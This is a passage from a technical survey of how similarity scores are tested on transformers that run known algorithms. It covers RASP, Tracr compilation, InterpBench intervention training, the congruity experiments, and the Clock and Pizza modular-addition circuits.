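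Grant tested the method on networks that see a series of tokens and must produce the same number of response tokens. Some were gated recurrent networks, which carry information forward in a hidden state, and others were two-layer transformers. Earlier analysis had found that the transformers recompute the count from the whole sequence at every step, so replacing the state at one step should not work as it does in a recurrent network. As expected, swaps between the hidden states of the two kinds of network mostly failed, but CKA and RSA gave scores that Grant thinks may be too high. The two kinds of network differed in both architecture and algorithm, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of each on the score.

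By contrast, RSA gave a low score to the input layers of recurrent networks that differed only in their random seed, even though swaps between them succeeded. Grant attributes part of this low score to rank correlation. With ordinary correlation, the RSA score was again close to its maximum.

Unlike a similarity score, the method requires training a rotation for each network and overwriting the activations of both. Overwriting is rarely possible in a brain, and although Grant offers a variant that trains with recordings alone, checking its result still requires intervening. The method also doesn't guarantee that the swapped coordinates are free of irrelevant activity. Lampinen and colleagues warn more generally that researchers usually choose what to intervene on by using regression or principal components, which favour high-variance features, and that a strong intervention on one mechanism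 can hide the contribution of another.

A successful swap may also provide little evidence about the algorithm. If the experimenter copies everything that affects behaviour, the expected output is the one the first network would have given. Two networks could pass this test at a late layer even if they reached the answer by different steps. To test a particular intermediate result, such as a running count, the experimenter has to know what output should follow when that result changes. That requires a hypothesis about the algorithm, which the experimenter has from the start only if they planted the algorithm themselves.

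## How transformers are built to run a chosen program

Researchers build a transformer that runs a chosen program by writing the program in the language RASP and compiling it into weights with Tracr. To get more realistic weights, they often train a new network to respond to interventions the same way the compiled one does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists compilation and this kind of training as two ways to get a model with a known explanation.

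### RASP

A transformer keeps a vector of numbers for each token of its input, such as a letter or word. Researchers call these vectors the residual stream, and each layer reads from them and adds its results back. Attention layers move information between positions. For every position, each attention head computes a weighted average of information from the positions it reads. The other layers, multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), process each position separately.

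*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), which is built around a transformer's two kinds of layer, attention and MLP. Every variable in RASP is a sequence with one value per position. A program starts with the sequences `tokens`, which is the input, and `indices`, which is 0, 1, 2 and so on. Elementwise operations compute a new value at each position from the values already there, as an MLP does. `select` compares every pair of positions and returns a matrix of ones and zeros. `aggregate` averages the values at the positions selected in each row of that matrix. Together, `select` and `aggregate` correspond to an attention head. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

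This program computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input x, a, x it gives these values:

| Position | Token | `is_x` | Row of the selection matrix | Average of `is_x` over selected positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 1 | 1 0 0 | 1 |
| 1 | a | 0 | 1 1 0 | 1/2 |
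| 2 | x | 1 | 1 1 1 | 2/3 |

Both ways of detecting a permutation can also be written in the language. For counting, `select(tokens, tokens, ==)` makes a matrix with a 1 wherever two tokens are equal, and `selector_width` counts the 1s in each row. On [1, 2, 2] the rows are 1 0 0, 0 1 1 and 0 1 1, so the counts are 1, 2, 2. For sorting, a program can count how many tokens are smaller than each token. On [3, 1, 2] this gives 2, 0, 1, which are the tokens' positions in sorted order. A second `select` and an `aggregate` then move the tokens there.

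Trained transformers sometimes learn the program a person would write. When Weiss and colleagues trained a transformer to reverse its input, one of its heads attended in exactly the pattern that their program prescribes. For sorting, a transformer with one layer fewer than their program needs did just as well. It seems to have counted how often each letter occurred, which works when the alphabet is small. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, rewrote small trained transformers as RASP programs and used interventions to reduce each program to a sufficient part. The programs were often short and readable when the transformer could handle inputs longer than those in training. So RASP programs are plausible models of what small transformers learn, even though compiled weights are not.

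### From program to weights

Weiss and colleagues left the conversion to actual weights to others. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, supplied a compiler that does it in six steps:

1. Trace the program as a graph. In the example, `tokens` leads to `is_x`, and `is_x` and `indices` lead to `frac_prevs`.
2. List the values that each variable can take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the input length are.
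3. Translate each operation on its own, elementwise operations into MLPs and each `select` and `aggregate` into an attention head.
4. Assign these parts to layers, so that each comes after the parts it depends on.
5. Give each variable its own directions in the residual stream, perpendicular to those of every other variable and reserved for it in all layers.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

A variable with a few distinct values usually gets one direction per value, with a 1 in the direction of the current value and 0 in the others (a one-hot code). A numerical variable is stored as a magnitude along a single direction. An MLP that maps discrete values to discrete values is a lookup table, and one that computes a numerical function approximates it piece by piece.

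RASP requires a plain average over the selected positions, but an attention head's weights come from a softmax, which makes each weight proportional to e raised to a score. Tracr approximates the average by giving selected positions a score of 1 and the others 0, then multiplying all scores by 100, so an unselected position gets e⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight of a selected one. The weights must add up to 1 even when a row of the selection matrix is empty, so Tracr also puts a marker at the start of every input and gives it a score of 1/2 before the multiplication. The marker then gets almost all the weight if no other position is selected, and almost none otherwise.

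The marker also makes it possible to count the tokens a head selects. If the head attends equally to the marker and to w selected tokens, the marker's share of the attention is 1/(1 + w), and an MLP can recover w as 1/share − 1. For each 2 in [1, 2, 2], the share is 1/3, so the count is 2.

Compiling the example program for a vocabulary of four letters produces a transformer whose residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input (the tokens, the positions, the marker and a constant), one holds `is_x` and one holds `frac_prevs`. One MLP and one attention head do all the computation. The network also has two layers that do nothing, because attention layers and MLPs must alternate, starting with attention.

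### What is wrong with compiled networks as test cases

The algorithm a compiled network runs is reliably known, but the network is a poor test case for a similarity score because it differs from trained networks. Most of its weights and activations are zero, and each variable lines up with particular neurons. Its heads use hard attention, whereas trained heads can spread their attention unevenly. It also lacks superposition, which trained networks are thought to use to store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. Lindner and colleagues therefore regard success on compiled networks as a minimum bar for an interpretability method, not a full validation.

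Of these defects, alignment with neurons makes no difference to CKA, Procrustes distance, linear predictivity or SVCCA, because rotations don't change their scores. The reserved directions matter more, because the input stays in the residual stream through every layer, whether or not later layers use it. For example, the compiled program above can be compared with one that looks for the letter a instead of x. Linear CKA, calculated over all sequences of four letters from a, b, c and x, with one row per position and the marker left out, is 0.90 between the two final residual streams but 0.11 between the output variables alone. The high score comes from the input that both networks store.

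Another problem is that compiling a program again gives the same network, which leaves a score no different implementations to group.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by compressing them. They froze the compiled weights and trained one matrix W that squeezes the D dimensions of the residual stream into d. Every layer reads from and writes to the smaller space through W. The training loss penalizes differences from the original network in both the final output and each layer's output. For the example program, they compressed the residual stream from 14 dimensions to 6 without losing accuracy. With 8 dimensions, W mostly kept `is_x` and `frac_prevs` separate, dropped the letters the task does not need, and packed the position codes into overlapping directions.

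The results were worse for a program that sorts lists without duplicates. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8, where 1 is a match. Lindner and colleagues traced the gap to the variable that holds each token's target position. The compiled network stores it as a one-hot code, while the compressed network seems to store it as a single number. They concluded that the compiler's annotations were no longer an exact ground truth.

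How serious this is depends on the level of description. The compressed network may still compute target positions and then move the tokens, in which case it runs the same program but encodes one variable differently. Cosine similarity cannot show whether the program is the same, because the score falls either way. An intervention could, and the next method builds interventions into training.

### Strict interchange intervention training

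Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, start from a compiled transformer and a new one with random weights and usually more attention heads. They assign each head of the compiled network to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new one, and each MLP to the MLP in the same layer. The assigned components form the circuit. Training then uses pairs of inputs, a base b and a source s, and takes three measurements for each pair:

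1. Pick a component V of the compiled network and the matching component V′ of the new one. Run each network on b with its component's activations taken from s. The two outputs should agree.
2. Pick a component U of the new network that is outside the circuit. Run the new network on b with U's activations taken from s. The output should still be the correct answer for b.
3. Run the new network on b without any swap. The output should be correct.

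If D measures the difference between two outputs, the loss is a weighted sum of three terms:

D(compiled(b, V ← s), new(b, V′ ← s)) + D(correct(b), new(b, U ← s)) + D(correct(b), new(b)).

Suppose the base is x, a, x, the source is a, a, x, and V is the MLP that computes `is_x`. Without a swap, the compiled network returns 1, 1/2, 2/3. With `is_x` taken from the source, it averages 0, 0, 1 and returns 0, 0, 1/3. The first term pushes the new network to also return 0, 0, 1/3 when the same swap is made in its own MLP.

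The first and third terms are the older method, interchange intervention training, and the second makes it strict. Without the second term, training does not constrain the components outside the circuit, so they can do part of the computation even when every swap inside the circuit has the right effect. When Gupta and colleagues left the term out, swapping components outside the circuit often changed the output. When they included it, swapping any one of these components changed at most 9% of outputs in their 16 main networks, and almost none in most of them.

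All 16 networks also responded correctly to every swap in the validation data, inside and outside the circuit. Their weights are much closer to those of ordinary networks than the compiled networks' weights are. For the program that computes the fraction of x's, Gupta and colleagues compared histograms of the weights using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. It was 0.16 between the new network and an ordinarily trained one, and 6.87 between the compiled network and the ordinary one. Similar histograms are weak evidence of a similar mechanism, but an automatic method for finding circuits also behaved more alike on the new and ordinary networks than on the compiled and ordinary ones.

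### The available collections

*TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) provides 121 RASP programs with their compiled transformers. Language models wrote some of the programs and people wrote the rest. Most use only a few RASP operations, though the longest has 43. Some programs do not compile to equivalent weights, so the researchers used Tracr's own validator to remove them. They also ran each program and its compiled network on 1,000 inputs to confirm that both gave the right outputs.

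InterpBench contains 86 transformers trained with the strict method. Of these, 85 come from compiled programs, including 59 from TracrBench, and one follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers found in the language model GPT-2.

Two newer papers build on InterpBench. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) traces each of the 163 components in 84 of its circuits back to the RASP variable the component carries. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) adds more pairs of programs and networks, because InterpBench has too few to train a circuit-finding method that works across tasks.

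Researchers made these collections to test methods that find or explain circuits, and the collections are less suited to testing similarity scores. The tasks are simple because people have to craft the circuits by hand, as *MIB* (2025) points out. Many of them apply one function to each token, such as squaring it, and the average circuit in Khan and colleagues' set has fewer than two components. Such networks have hardly any intermediate results to compare. The collections also mostly have one network per task, while testing similarity scores requires several programs per task and several networks per program, which Sun and Toneva had to make themselves.

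### How certain the label is after training

For trained networks, measurements replace the compiler's guarantee, and not all of them were favorable. Gupta and colleagues repeated their checks with other interventions, and setting a component's activations to zero revealed effects outside the circuit. In a network that tracks the balance of brackets, half of the outside components each changed about 75% or more of the outputs. This is the less worrying result, because the strict term only requires that an outside component not change the output when its activations are replaced with those from another input. The component may still add a constant that later layers rely on. Similarity scores that subtract the column means also remove such a constant. Gupta and colleagues add that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

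Replacing activations with their average over the data is a gentler test. Doing this to one outside component at a time had almost no effect, but doing it to all of them at once lowered accuracy on the 14 classification tasks to between 63% and 100%. In the network that computes the fraction of x's, no output stayed within 0.05 of the correct value, and 84% stayed within 0.25, a large error for a number between 0 and 1. Gupta and colleagues suggest that changing many components together pushes the activations outside their usual range. But replacing the outside components with their averages would change nothing if they were constant, so their activity must vary with the input, and the combined variation must affect the output.

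One possible cause is backup behaviour, in which an outside component takes over when another is disturbed. Training that swaps one component at a time does not penalise this. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main networks that way. For the 69 networks they added later, they gave each outside component a 50% chance of being swapped, so several could be swapped in the same run.

Activity that varies outside the circuit can also affect a similarity score without affecting the output, as the unused neurons did in the earlier counterexample. Sun and Toneva note that many mechanisms in their larger networks may play no part in the planted program. An experimenter who compares whole residual streams includes the activity of any such mechanisms in the comparison.

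The strict method matches whole heads and MLPs, so it also leaves open how a component encodes its variable and what else the component carries. In the example, the new network's MLP might copy the whole token instead of computing `is_x`, and the next attention head might then pick out the x's. Every swap would still give the right result, because the copied tokens determine `is_x`. With four equally common letters, linear CKA between that MLP's output and one that holds only `is_x` is 0.58. The two networks would have the same component-level label, although one identifies the x's a layer later than the other.

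## Six algorithms for one task: a test on 600 transformers

Sun and Toneva wrote six programs for one task and trained 100 transformers to run each one. They then tested whether a distance based on linear regression could separate the networks by program.

### The six programs

The task is permutation detection, as in the earlier example, but with ten numbers from 1 to 10. The table shows what each program does with two shorter lists.

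| Program | Steps | On [3, 1, 2] | On [1, 2, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences | Sort, subtract each entry from the next, check that all results are equal | 1, 1: yes | 1, 0: no |
| Countdown | Sort in descending order, add each entry's position (0, 1, 2, …), check that all results are equal | 3, 3, 3: yes | 2, 3, 3: no |
| Mirror | Sort, add each entry to its counterpart in the reversed list, check that all sums are equal | 4, 4, 4: yes | 3, 4, 3: no |
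| Parity | Sort, check that odd and even entries alternate | odd, even, odd: yes | odd, even, even: no |
| Repeats | Check whether any two entries are equal | none: yes | 2 and 2: no |
| Ranks | Replace each entry with the number of smaller entries, check whether any two results are equal | 2, 0, 1: yes | 0, 1, 1: no |

Sun and Toneva group Differences, Countdown, Mirror and Parity as sorting programs, and Repeats and Ranks as counting programs. For Repeats, they list two further steps that add neighbouring entries and check that the sums are equal, but the program's first check already determines the answer.

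Taken literally, two of the descriptions accept lists that are not permutations. Differences accepts a list of ten 4s, because all its differences are 0. Mirror accepts a list of five 5s and five 6s, because every sum is 11. By direct count, Mirror accepts at least 32 million of the 10 billion possible lists, although only 3.6 million lists are permutations. The compiled programs may include a check that the descriptions leave out. If they do not, Mirror's networks should give different answers from the others on some lists, and a similarity score could reflect those different answers rather than the different methods.

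### The 600 networks

Sun and Toneva wrote the programs in RASP and compiled them with Tracr. They then used the strict intervention training of Gupta and colleagues to produce 100 new networks from each compiled network. The new networks have 2 to 6 layers, 2 to 8 attention heads and residual streams of 32 to 2,048 dimensions.

All 600 networks reached at least 96% accuracy, but Sun and Toneva do not report how they chose the test lists. Only about one random list in 2,800 is a permutation, so a network that always answered no would be right more than 99.9% of the time on random lists. Unless permutations made up a large share of the test, 96% accuracy is not good evidence that the networks do the task.

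### How congruity works

To compare two networks, Sun and Toneva place the activations of all layers side by side in one wide matrix per network. For matrices X and Y, the distance is

d(X, Y) = max( min over A of ‖XA − Y‖, min over B of ‖X − YB‖ ),

where A and B may rotate or shrink the activations but not stretch them. The distance is therefore the error in whichever direction is harder to predict.

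Unlike linear predictivity, this distance depends on scale. If X and Y each consist of the same single neuron, but its activations are ten times as large in Y, the map from X to Y cannot multiply by ten, so the distance is large. Elsewhere, Sun and Toneva describe the measurement only as a learned linear regression, so it is unclear whether the experiments enforced the limit on stretching.

Congruity uses these distances only to ask which of two networks is closer to a third. For a sorting program and a counting program, the procedure is:

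1. Set a running total s to 0.
2. Draw two networks that sort, S and S\*, and two that count, C and C\*.
3. Add 1 to s if S is at least as close to S\* as it is to C.
4. Add 1 to s if C is at least as close to C\* as it is to S.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been n rounds, then return 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If networks that run the same program are always closer to each other, every round adds 2, so s/n is 2 and congruity is 0. If the distance has nothing to do with the program, each comparison adds 1 about half the time, so s/n and congruity are both about 1. As an intermediate example, if four rounds add 2, 1, 2 and 2, s/n is 7/4 and congruity is 0.25.

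In their conference presentation, Sun and Toneva describe two networks as congruent if nobody can reliably tell their representations apart across such variants. The formula does not always match this description, because it adds the two comparisons. Suppose all sorting networks have identical activations, and each counting network lies at a distance of 1 from them, in its own perpendicular direction. Any two counting networks are then √2 apart. Step 3 always adds 1, because S\* is at distance 0 from S and C is at distance 1, while step 4 never adds 1, because C is closer to S than to C\*. So s/n is 1 and congruity is 1, even though the two sets have no network in common and are easy to tell apart. Reporting the results of steps 3 and 4 separately would reveal such cases.

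Ties cause the opposite error. Steps 3 and 4 count a tie as closeness, so if all the networks had identical activations, s/n would be 2 and congruity would be 0. Trained networks are unlikely to match exactly, but an unconstrained regression fits every target perfectly when there are enough neurons and few enough inputs, so all distances are 0.

### Results on the six programs

Sun and Toneva found high congruity between networks that ran the same program. They started from the assumption that two networks do not share a program, and used bootstrapped 95% confidence intervals to decide which pairs of programs were distinguishable. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so they suggest it could also measure how much programs differ.

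These averages are easier to interpret as success rates for single comparisons. A congruity of 0.01 corresponds to an s/n of 1.99, which means that a network was closer to one with the same program in about 99.5% of comparisons. For 0.43, the rate is about 79%. (Both conversions assume that s/n was above 1, as it should be if sharing a program brings networks closer.)

The high congruity between networks that run the same program is much weaker evidence than the low congruity between sorting and counting. If S, S\* and C all come from the same 100 networks, nothing distinguishes S\* from C, so each is equally likely to be closer to S. The expected congruity is then 1 for any distance, including one that returns random numbers. Sun and Toneva use this symmetry to justify the method. They also conclude from the high values that networks with the same program have approximately equivalent representations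 under linear maps. That does not follow, because congruity would be high even if the networks were far apart.

The low values do not have this problem, because a random distance would not produce them. They show that the distance passes the two-sided test for sorting against counting on these 600 networks. The result is more convincing because the widths of the networks' residual streams differ by a factor of up to 64.

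### Other differences between the sets

All 100 networks for a program come from the same compiled transformer. Intervention training keeps each variable in its original layer, so the set doesn't include networks that run the same program with one step a layer later or split between two heads. The distance between sets could therefore reflect how the steps are arranged as well as the steps themselves.

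An experimenter could test this by compiling each program in two layouts and training a set of networks from each layout. If the distance tracks the program, congruity between the two sets should be close to 1. Symmetry would not guarantee that result, because the two sets would have different origins. Sun and Toneva do not report such a test.

Depth may also differ between the sets, because a new network needs at least as many layers as the compiled one, and longer programs may need more layers. Sun and Toneva give the range of sizes only for the whole collection, not for each set. The distance includes all layers, so if the sorting networks were generally deeper than the counting networks, depth could explain part of the separation.

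The sorting programs are a useful case because their intermediate results are closely related. Suppose the networks stored these results as plain numbers. A descending list is an ascending list with its neurons in reverse order. After sorting, Differences, Countdown and Mirror all compute linear functions of the sorted list, apart from constants. Since the networks also hold the sorted list itself, an ordinary regression could predict the results of any of the three from those of any other, up to the final check. If congruity between these three programs was well below 1, the reason must be the final check, how the networks encode numbers, the limit on stretching, or something unrelated to the program. Of these, only the final check is a difference between the programs as the table describes them.

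Ranks begins with the same step as the usual way to sort in RASP. Sun and Toneva assembled their programs from existing InterpBench routines, and if those routines sort in the usual way, Ranks shares an intermediate result with all four sorting programs. Yet its congruity with them must have been close to zero, since the average was 0.01. Either the later steps affected the distance more than the shared one did, or the distance reflected something else.

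Even if none of these concerns mattered, the result would be about sets of networks. A single distance between two trained networks does not show whether they run the same algorithm, because measuring congruity requires comparing variants of each. If a network's algorithm is unknown, the experimenter has to make the variants by changing parts that do not affect the output.

### What the bounds prove

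Sun and Toneva prove two bounds to explain why representation distance should be informative about the algorithm. Let D be the Hausdorff distance between the two algorithms' sets of implementations, and d the representation distance between one network for each algorithm. Then

D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d + 2ω + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ

D ≥ (d − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (L + 1).

The other symbols stand for the following quantities:

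- **κ₁ and κ₂** are the spreads of the two sets. Each is the largest distance between two implementations of the same algorithm.
- **δ₁ and δ₂** limit how far each layer may depart from the output. A linear map must predict the output from any layer to within δ, and another must predict that layer from the output to within δ. Neither map may stretch.
- **Δ** limits the difference between the two networks' outputs.
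- **L** limits how strongly representations react to changes inside the network. A change of size 1 in the implementation may change the representation by at most L.
- **ω** is the error in recovering the measured parts of the network from its representation.

The proofs also require that the distance between implementations depend only on a fixed set of measured parts, and that differences in what the representations reveal about those parts be no larger than d. For the upper bound, the first network's architecture must also be able to run the second algorithm with layers that meet the δ₁ condition.

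The bounds may establish little. For example, if both spreads are 3, both δs are 1, ω and Δ are 0, L is 1 and d is 0.5, the upper bound is 3 + 3 + 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 8.5 and the lower bound is (0.5 − 2)/2 = −0.75. If the representations matched perfectly, the upper bound would fall only to 8. Two implementations of the same algorithm may already be 3 apart, so an upper bound of 8 does not establish that the algorithms are similar. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that representations become uninformative when the spreads are large, and they expect large spreads in their own experiment because the bigger networks may contain many unused mechanisms.

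The lower bound can never show that two algorithms differ. Sun and Toneva prove in one of their lemmas that, under the same conditions, d is at most δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ. The numerator is therefore never positive, so the bound is at most zero, and a distance is always at least zero anyway.

The lemma holds because the condition on δ is demanding. A layer that stores the sorted list has different activations for different lists, but the answer for most of those lists is "no". If the network gives two of them the same output, any function of the output must predict the same activations for both. If the activations are 6 apart, the prediction is off by at least 3 for one of them. Since δ covers the worst case over all inputs, it must be at least 3. The more a layer stores about intermediate results, the larger δ has to be. δ can be small only if the layers hold little more than the answer, and such layers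 would not distinguish sorting from counting.

Sun and Toneva also link these quantities to congruity. They give a lower limit on the probability p that a network is closer to another implementation of its own algorithm than to one of the other algorithm:

p ≥ 1 − min over ε > 0 of ( P[within-algorithm distance > κ₁ + ε] + P[between-algorithm distance < D − ε] ).

The inequality is meant to show that congruity should be low unless implementations of one algorithm are unusually far apart or implementations of different algorithms are unusually close. As printed, it allows ε to be arbitrarily large, and both probabilities shrink to zero as ε grows. That would make p equal to 1 for any two algorithms, even identical ones, for which p is 1/2 by symmetry. The argument works only if ε is at most half of D − κ₁, which requires the gap between the algorithms to be larger than the spread within one.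 The evidence for congruity therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

### GPT-2 and Pythia

Sun and Toneva next applied congruity to language models that nobody had trained to run a particular program. The task was indirect-object identification, in which a model should continue "After Anna and Tom arrived, Anna handed the keys to" with "Tom". The models came from OpenAI's GPT-2 and EleutherAI's Pythia families and had between 85 million and 2.9 billion parameters.

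The labels come from reverse engineering. Sun and Toneva cite Merullo and colleagues (2024), who reported that GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium use the same circuit for this task. They also cite Tigges and colleagues (2024), who reported that Pythia models of all sizes share a circuit that differs from GPT-2's.

Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by overwriting the outputs of attention heads outside the circuit with the values those heads produce when the two names in the sentence are swapped. They measured distances on 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.13 between the two families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. They do not state which family had which value, but the order in which they discuss the families suggests 0.73 for Pythia and 0.92 for GPT-2.

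The pattern had two exceptions. Congruity was elevated between Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium, and between Pythia-410M and GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva do not know why, but they suggest that the models' name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output, may be subtly similar.

The averages match the circuit labels, but they would also match labels based on family alone. Models in the same family share their training data and much of their design, and similarity scores can pick up differences in data and design between families even when the algorithms are the same. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) compares various scores and finds that those allowing more flexible maps separate model families less well. A stronger test would use two models from one family with different circuits, or two models from different families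 with the same circuit.

The high values within families are also surprising. All variants of GPT-2 small have the same weights, while GPT-2 medium is a larger network with different weights, so one would expect two variants of GPT-2 small to be closer to each other than to any variant of GPT-2 medium. That would give a congruity near 0. At 0.92, a model is closer to its own variant in only about half of the comparisons. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also suggests that variants should be close. When its experiments restricted language models to an extracted circuit, the median linear CKA between the restricted and full models' residual streams was still at least 0.93. Its intervention differed from Sun and Toneva's, but it also changed components outside the circuit.

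Several explanations are possible. Swapping the names may change the activations more than removing components does. The regression may be too imprecise to detect how close two variants are. Or one of the two comparisons in each round may nearly always add 1 and the other almost never, as with the identical sorting networks. The averages may also include comparisons of a model with itself, which would be near 1 by symmetry. Sun and Toneva report congruity but not the underlying distances, which would help decide between these explanations.

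*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that raw similarity scores can be systematically biased when there are few inputs and many dimensions. Here, 200 sentences are few relative to the number of dimensions, because GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions and Sun and Toneva's distance combines several layers.

Ten variants per model may also be too few. Sun and Toneva prove that a random sample is enough to estimate the spread of an algorithm's implementations, with a probability of failure of at most q, if it contains at least

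(ln C + ln(1/q)) / p

variants. Here C is the number of small clusters needed to cover all the implementations, and p is the chance that a random variant falls in the rarest cluster. With ten equally likely clusters and q = 0.05, the formula gives 53. A smaller sample may happen to be enough, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

Sun and Toneva also compared different tasks within GPT-2 by measuring congruity between the circuit it uses to label words by part of speech and its activations while it predicts the next token of ordinary text. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens. It was higher when the next token was a closing bracket, a closing quotation mark or punctuation that ends a sentence. For articles and prepositions, it did not differ significantly from the overall value. This pattern matched their expectation that predicting some punctuation depends mainly on grammar. But nobody knows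 which algorithm GPT-2 uses to predict a full stop, so these congruity scores can't be checked against a known algorithm.

### Other scores remain untested

Sun and Toneva used only their regression-based distance. No published study appears to have tested whether CKA, Procrustes distance or SVCCA recovers the planted programs in compiled transformers or the InterpBench networks. Using another score would be easy, because congruity requires only a way to decide which of two networks is closer to a third. Sun and Toneva mention kernel-based scores as an alternative, and they have released their code.

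Some related studies combine similarity scores with circuit analysis, but in networks without planted mechanisms. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026), for example, computes linear CKA between GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate it, and separately analyses the circuits the two models use for indirect-object identification. It computes CKA on short stories, averaging each layer's activations over all the words in a text, while its circuit labels come from a different task.

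The success of Sun and Toneva's distance on the 600 networks does not indicate how CKA would do. *Contravariance Theory* cites a 2024 comparison in which ridge regression scores and CKA scores correlated at only 0.67 across a collection of models. The wider networks have plenty of room for activity irrelevant to the task, which could make CKA and RSA worse at grouping networks that run the same program. But the finding that less flexible scores separate model families better suggests that CKA might be better at separating different programs.

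It is also unclear whether any of these results would carry over to algorithms that networks find on their own. People chose the six programs for their clarity and wrote them in steps that a compiler can translate. Lindner and colleagues caution that trained models could use more varied algorithms than compiled ones.

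## Clock and Pizza: two circuits for modular addition

Modular addition gives the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p. On a clock face p is 12, so 10 + 3 gives 1. Small networks learn the task from examples, and it has become a standard test case for reverse engineering. In 2023 researchers described two circuits for it, now known as the Clock and the Pizza. Both give the right answer for every pair of inputs, but a similarity score that tracks algorithms should still group the networks by circuit.

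### Numbers on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of all pairs for p = 113. The network first memorised these pairs and only much later answered the others correctly, a delay known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues then examined the embedding, the vector that the network learns for each input number. They found that the embedding places the numbers on circles:

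E(a) = (cos(wa), sin(wa)), with w = 2πk/p.

The integer k is the frequency, the number of times the code goes round the circle as a runs from 0 to p. With p = 59 and k = 1, consecutive numbers are about 6 degrees apart. With k = 17, they are about 104 degrees apart, and 7 is next to 0 because 7 × 17 = 119 is one more than twice 59. Frequencies k and p − k go round the same circle in opposite directions, so there are 29 distinct frequencies for p = 59 and 56 for p = 113.

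A network usually has several circles. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed relied on frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Recurrent networks trained on modular addition also learn a small set of frequencies, according to *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025).

### The Clock

The Clock adds the angles of the two inputs. The cosine and sine of the summed angle follow from products of the embedded values:

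cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Attention can supply these products, because a head multiplies attention weights that depend on the inputs by vectors that also depend on the inputs. The output layer then gives each candidate answer c a score, its logit, and the network answers with the highest:

Clock logit = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c)).

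The logit reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder. But with p = 59 and k = 1, the candidates on either side still get 0.994. Adding the logits of several frequencies widens the gap, because their peaks coincide only at the correct answer. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a similar process in two-layer networks as majority voting among frequencies.

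Nanda and colleagues supported this account with measurements and interventions. The weights from the MLP to the logits act almost entirely on ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along each direction, the matching cosine or sine wave in a + b accounted for 93% to 98% of the variance. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits sharply increased the loss. Removing everything except those five frequencies reduced the loss by 70%.

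### The Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) investigated what happens when attention cannot multiply. They trained two one-layer transformers on addition modulo p = 59. Model B had ordinary attention. In Model A, they fixed the attention weights at a constant, so attention could only add the two embeddings. Model A still learned the task and placed the numbers on circles.

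The average of two points on a circle is

(E(a) + E(b))/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

This point lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre at half the answer's angle, and it can be on either side of the centre. With p = 59 and k = 1, the pairs (3, 5) and (33, 34) both have the answer 8, since 33 + 34 − 59 = 8. Their averages lie in opposite directions, at 4 and 33.5 steps round the circle. The network therefore has to ignore the sign of the average and double its angle.

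Absolute values do both. The function |cos t| − |sin t| is close to a multiple of cos 2t, which accounts for 99% of its variance, and it does not change when t moves to the opposite side of the circle. An MLP can compute absolute values easily, because ReLU, its activation function, keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, and |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Combining a few absolute values gives approximately

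|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · (cos(w(a + b)), sin(w(a + b))),

and from there the output layer works as in the Clock:

Pizza logit = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

Trained networks use more terms than this. Zhong and colleagues analyzed one network weight by weight and found that it used 44 hidden neurons for a single circle.

The extra factor is the length of the average, and it makes the Pizza unreliable when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. For the pair (3, 5), with p = 59 and k = 1, the factor is about 0.99, and the correct answer leads the next candidate by 0.0056. For (0, 29), the factor is about 0.03, and the lead shrinks to 0.00015. In a Clock, the lead is 0.0057 for both pairs.

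A second frequency can cover the pairs on which the first is weak. At k = 2 the factor for (0, 29) is above 0.99. Zhong and colleagues found that Model A had learned such partners: each of its three main circles came with another at twice the frequency. At the doubled frequency the average already lies along the line at angle w(a + b), so no absolute value is necessary. Its contribution to the logits is

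−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)),

which supports the correct answer for nearly opposite pairs, at some cost to close ones. The partners mattered little by the end of training, and removing them lowered accuracy only to 99.7%.

### Telling the two circuits apart

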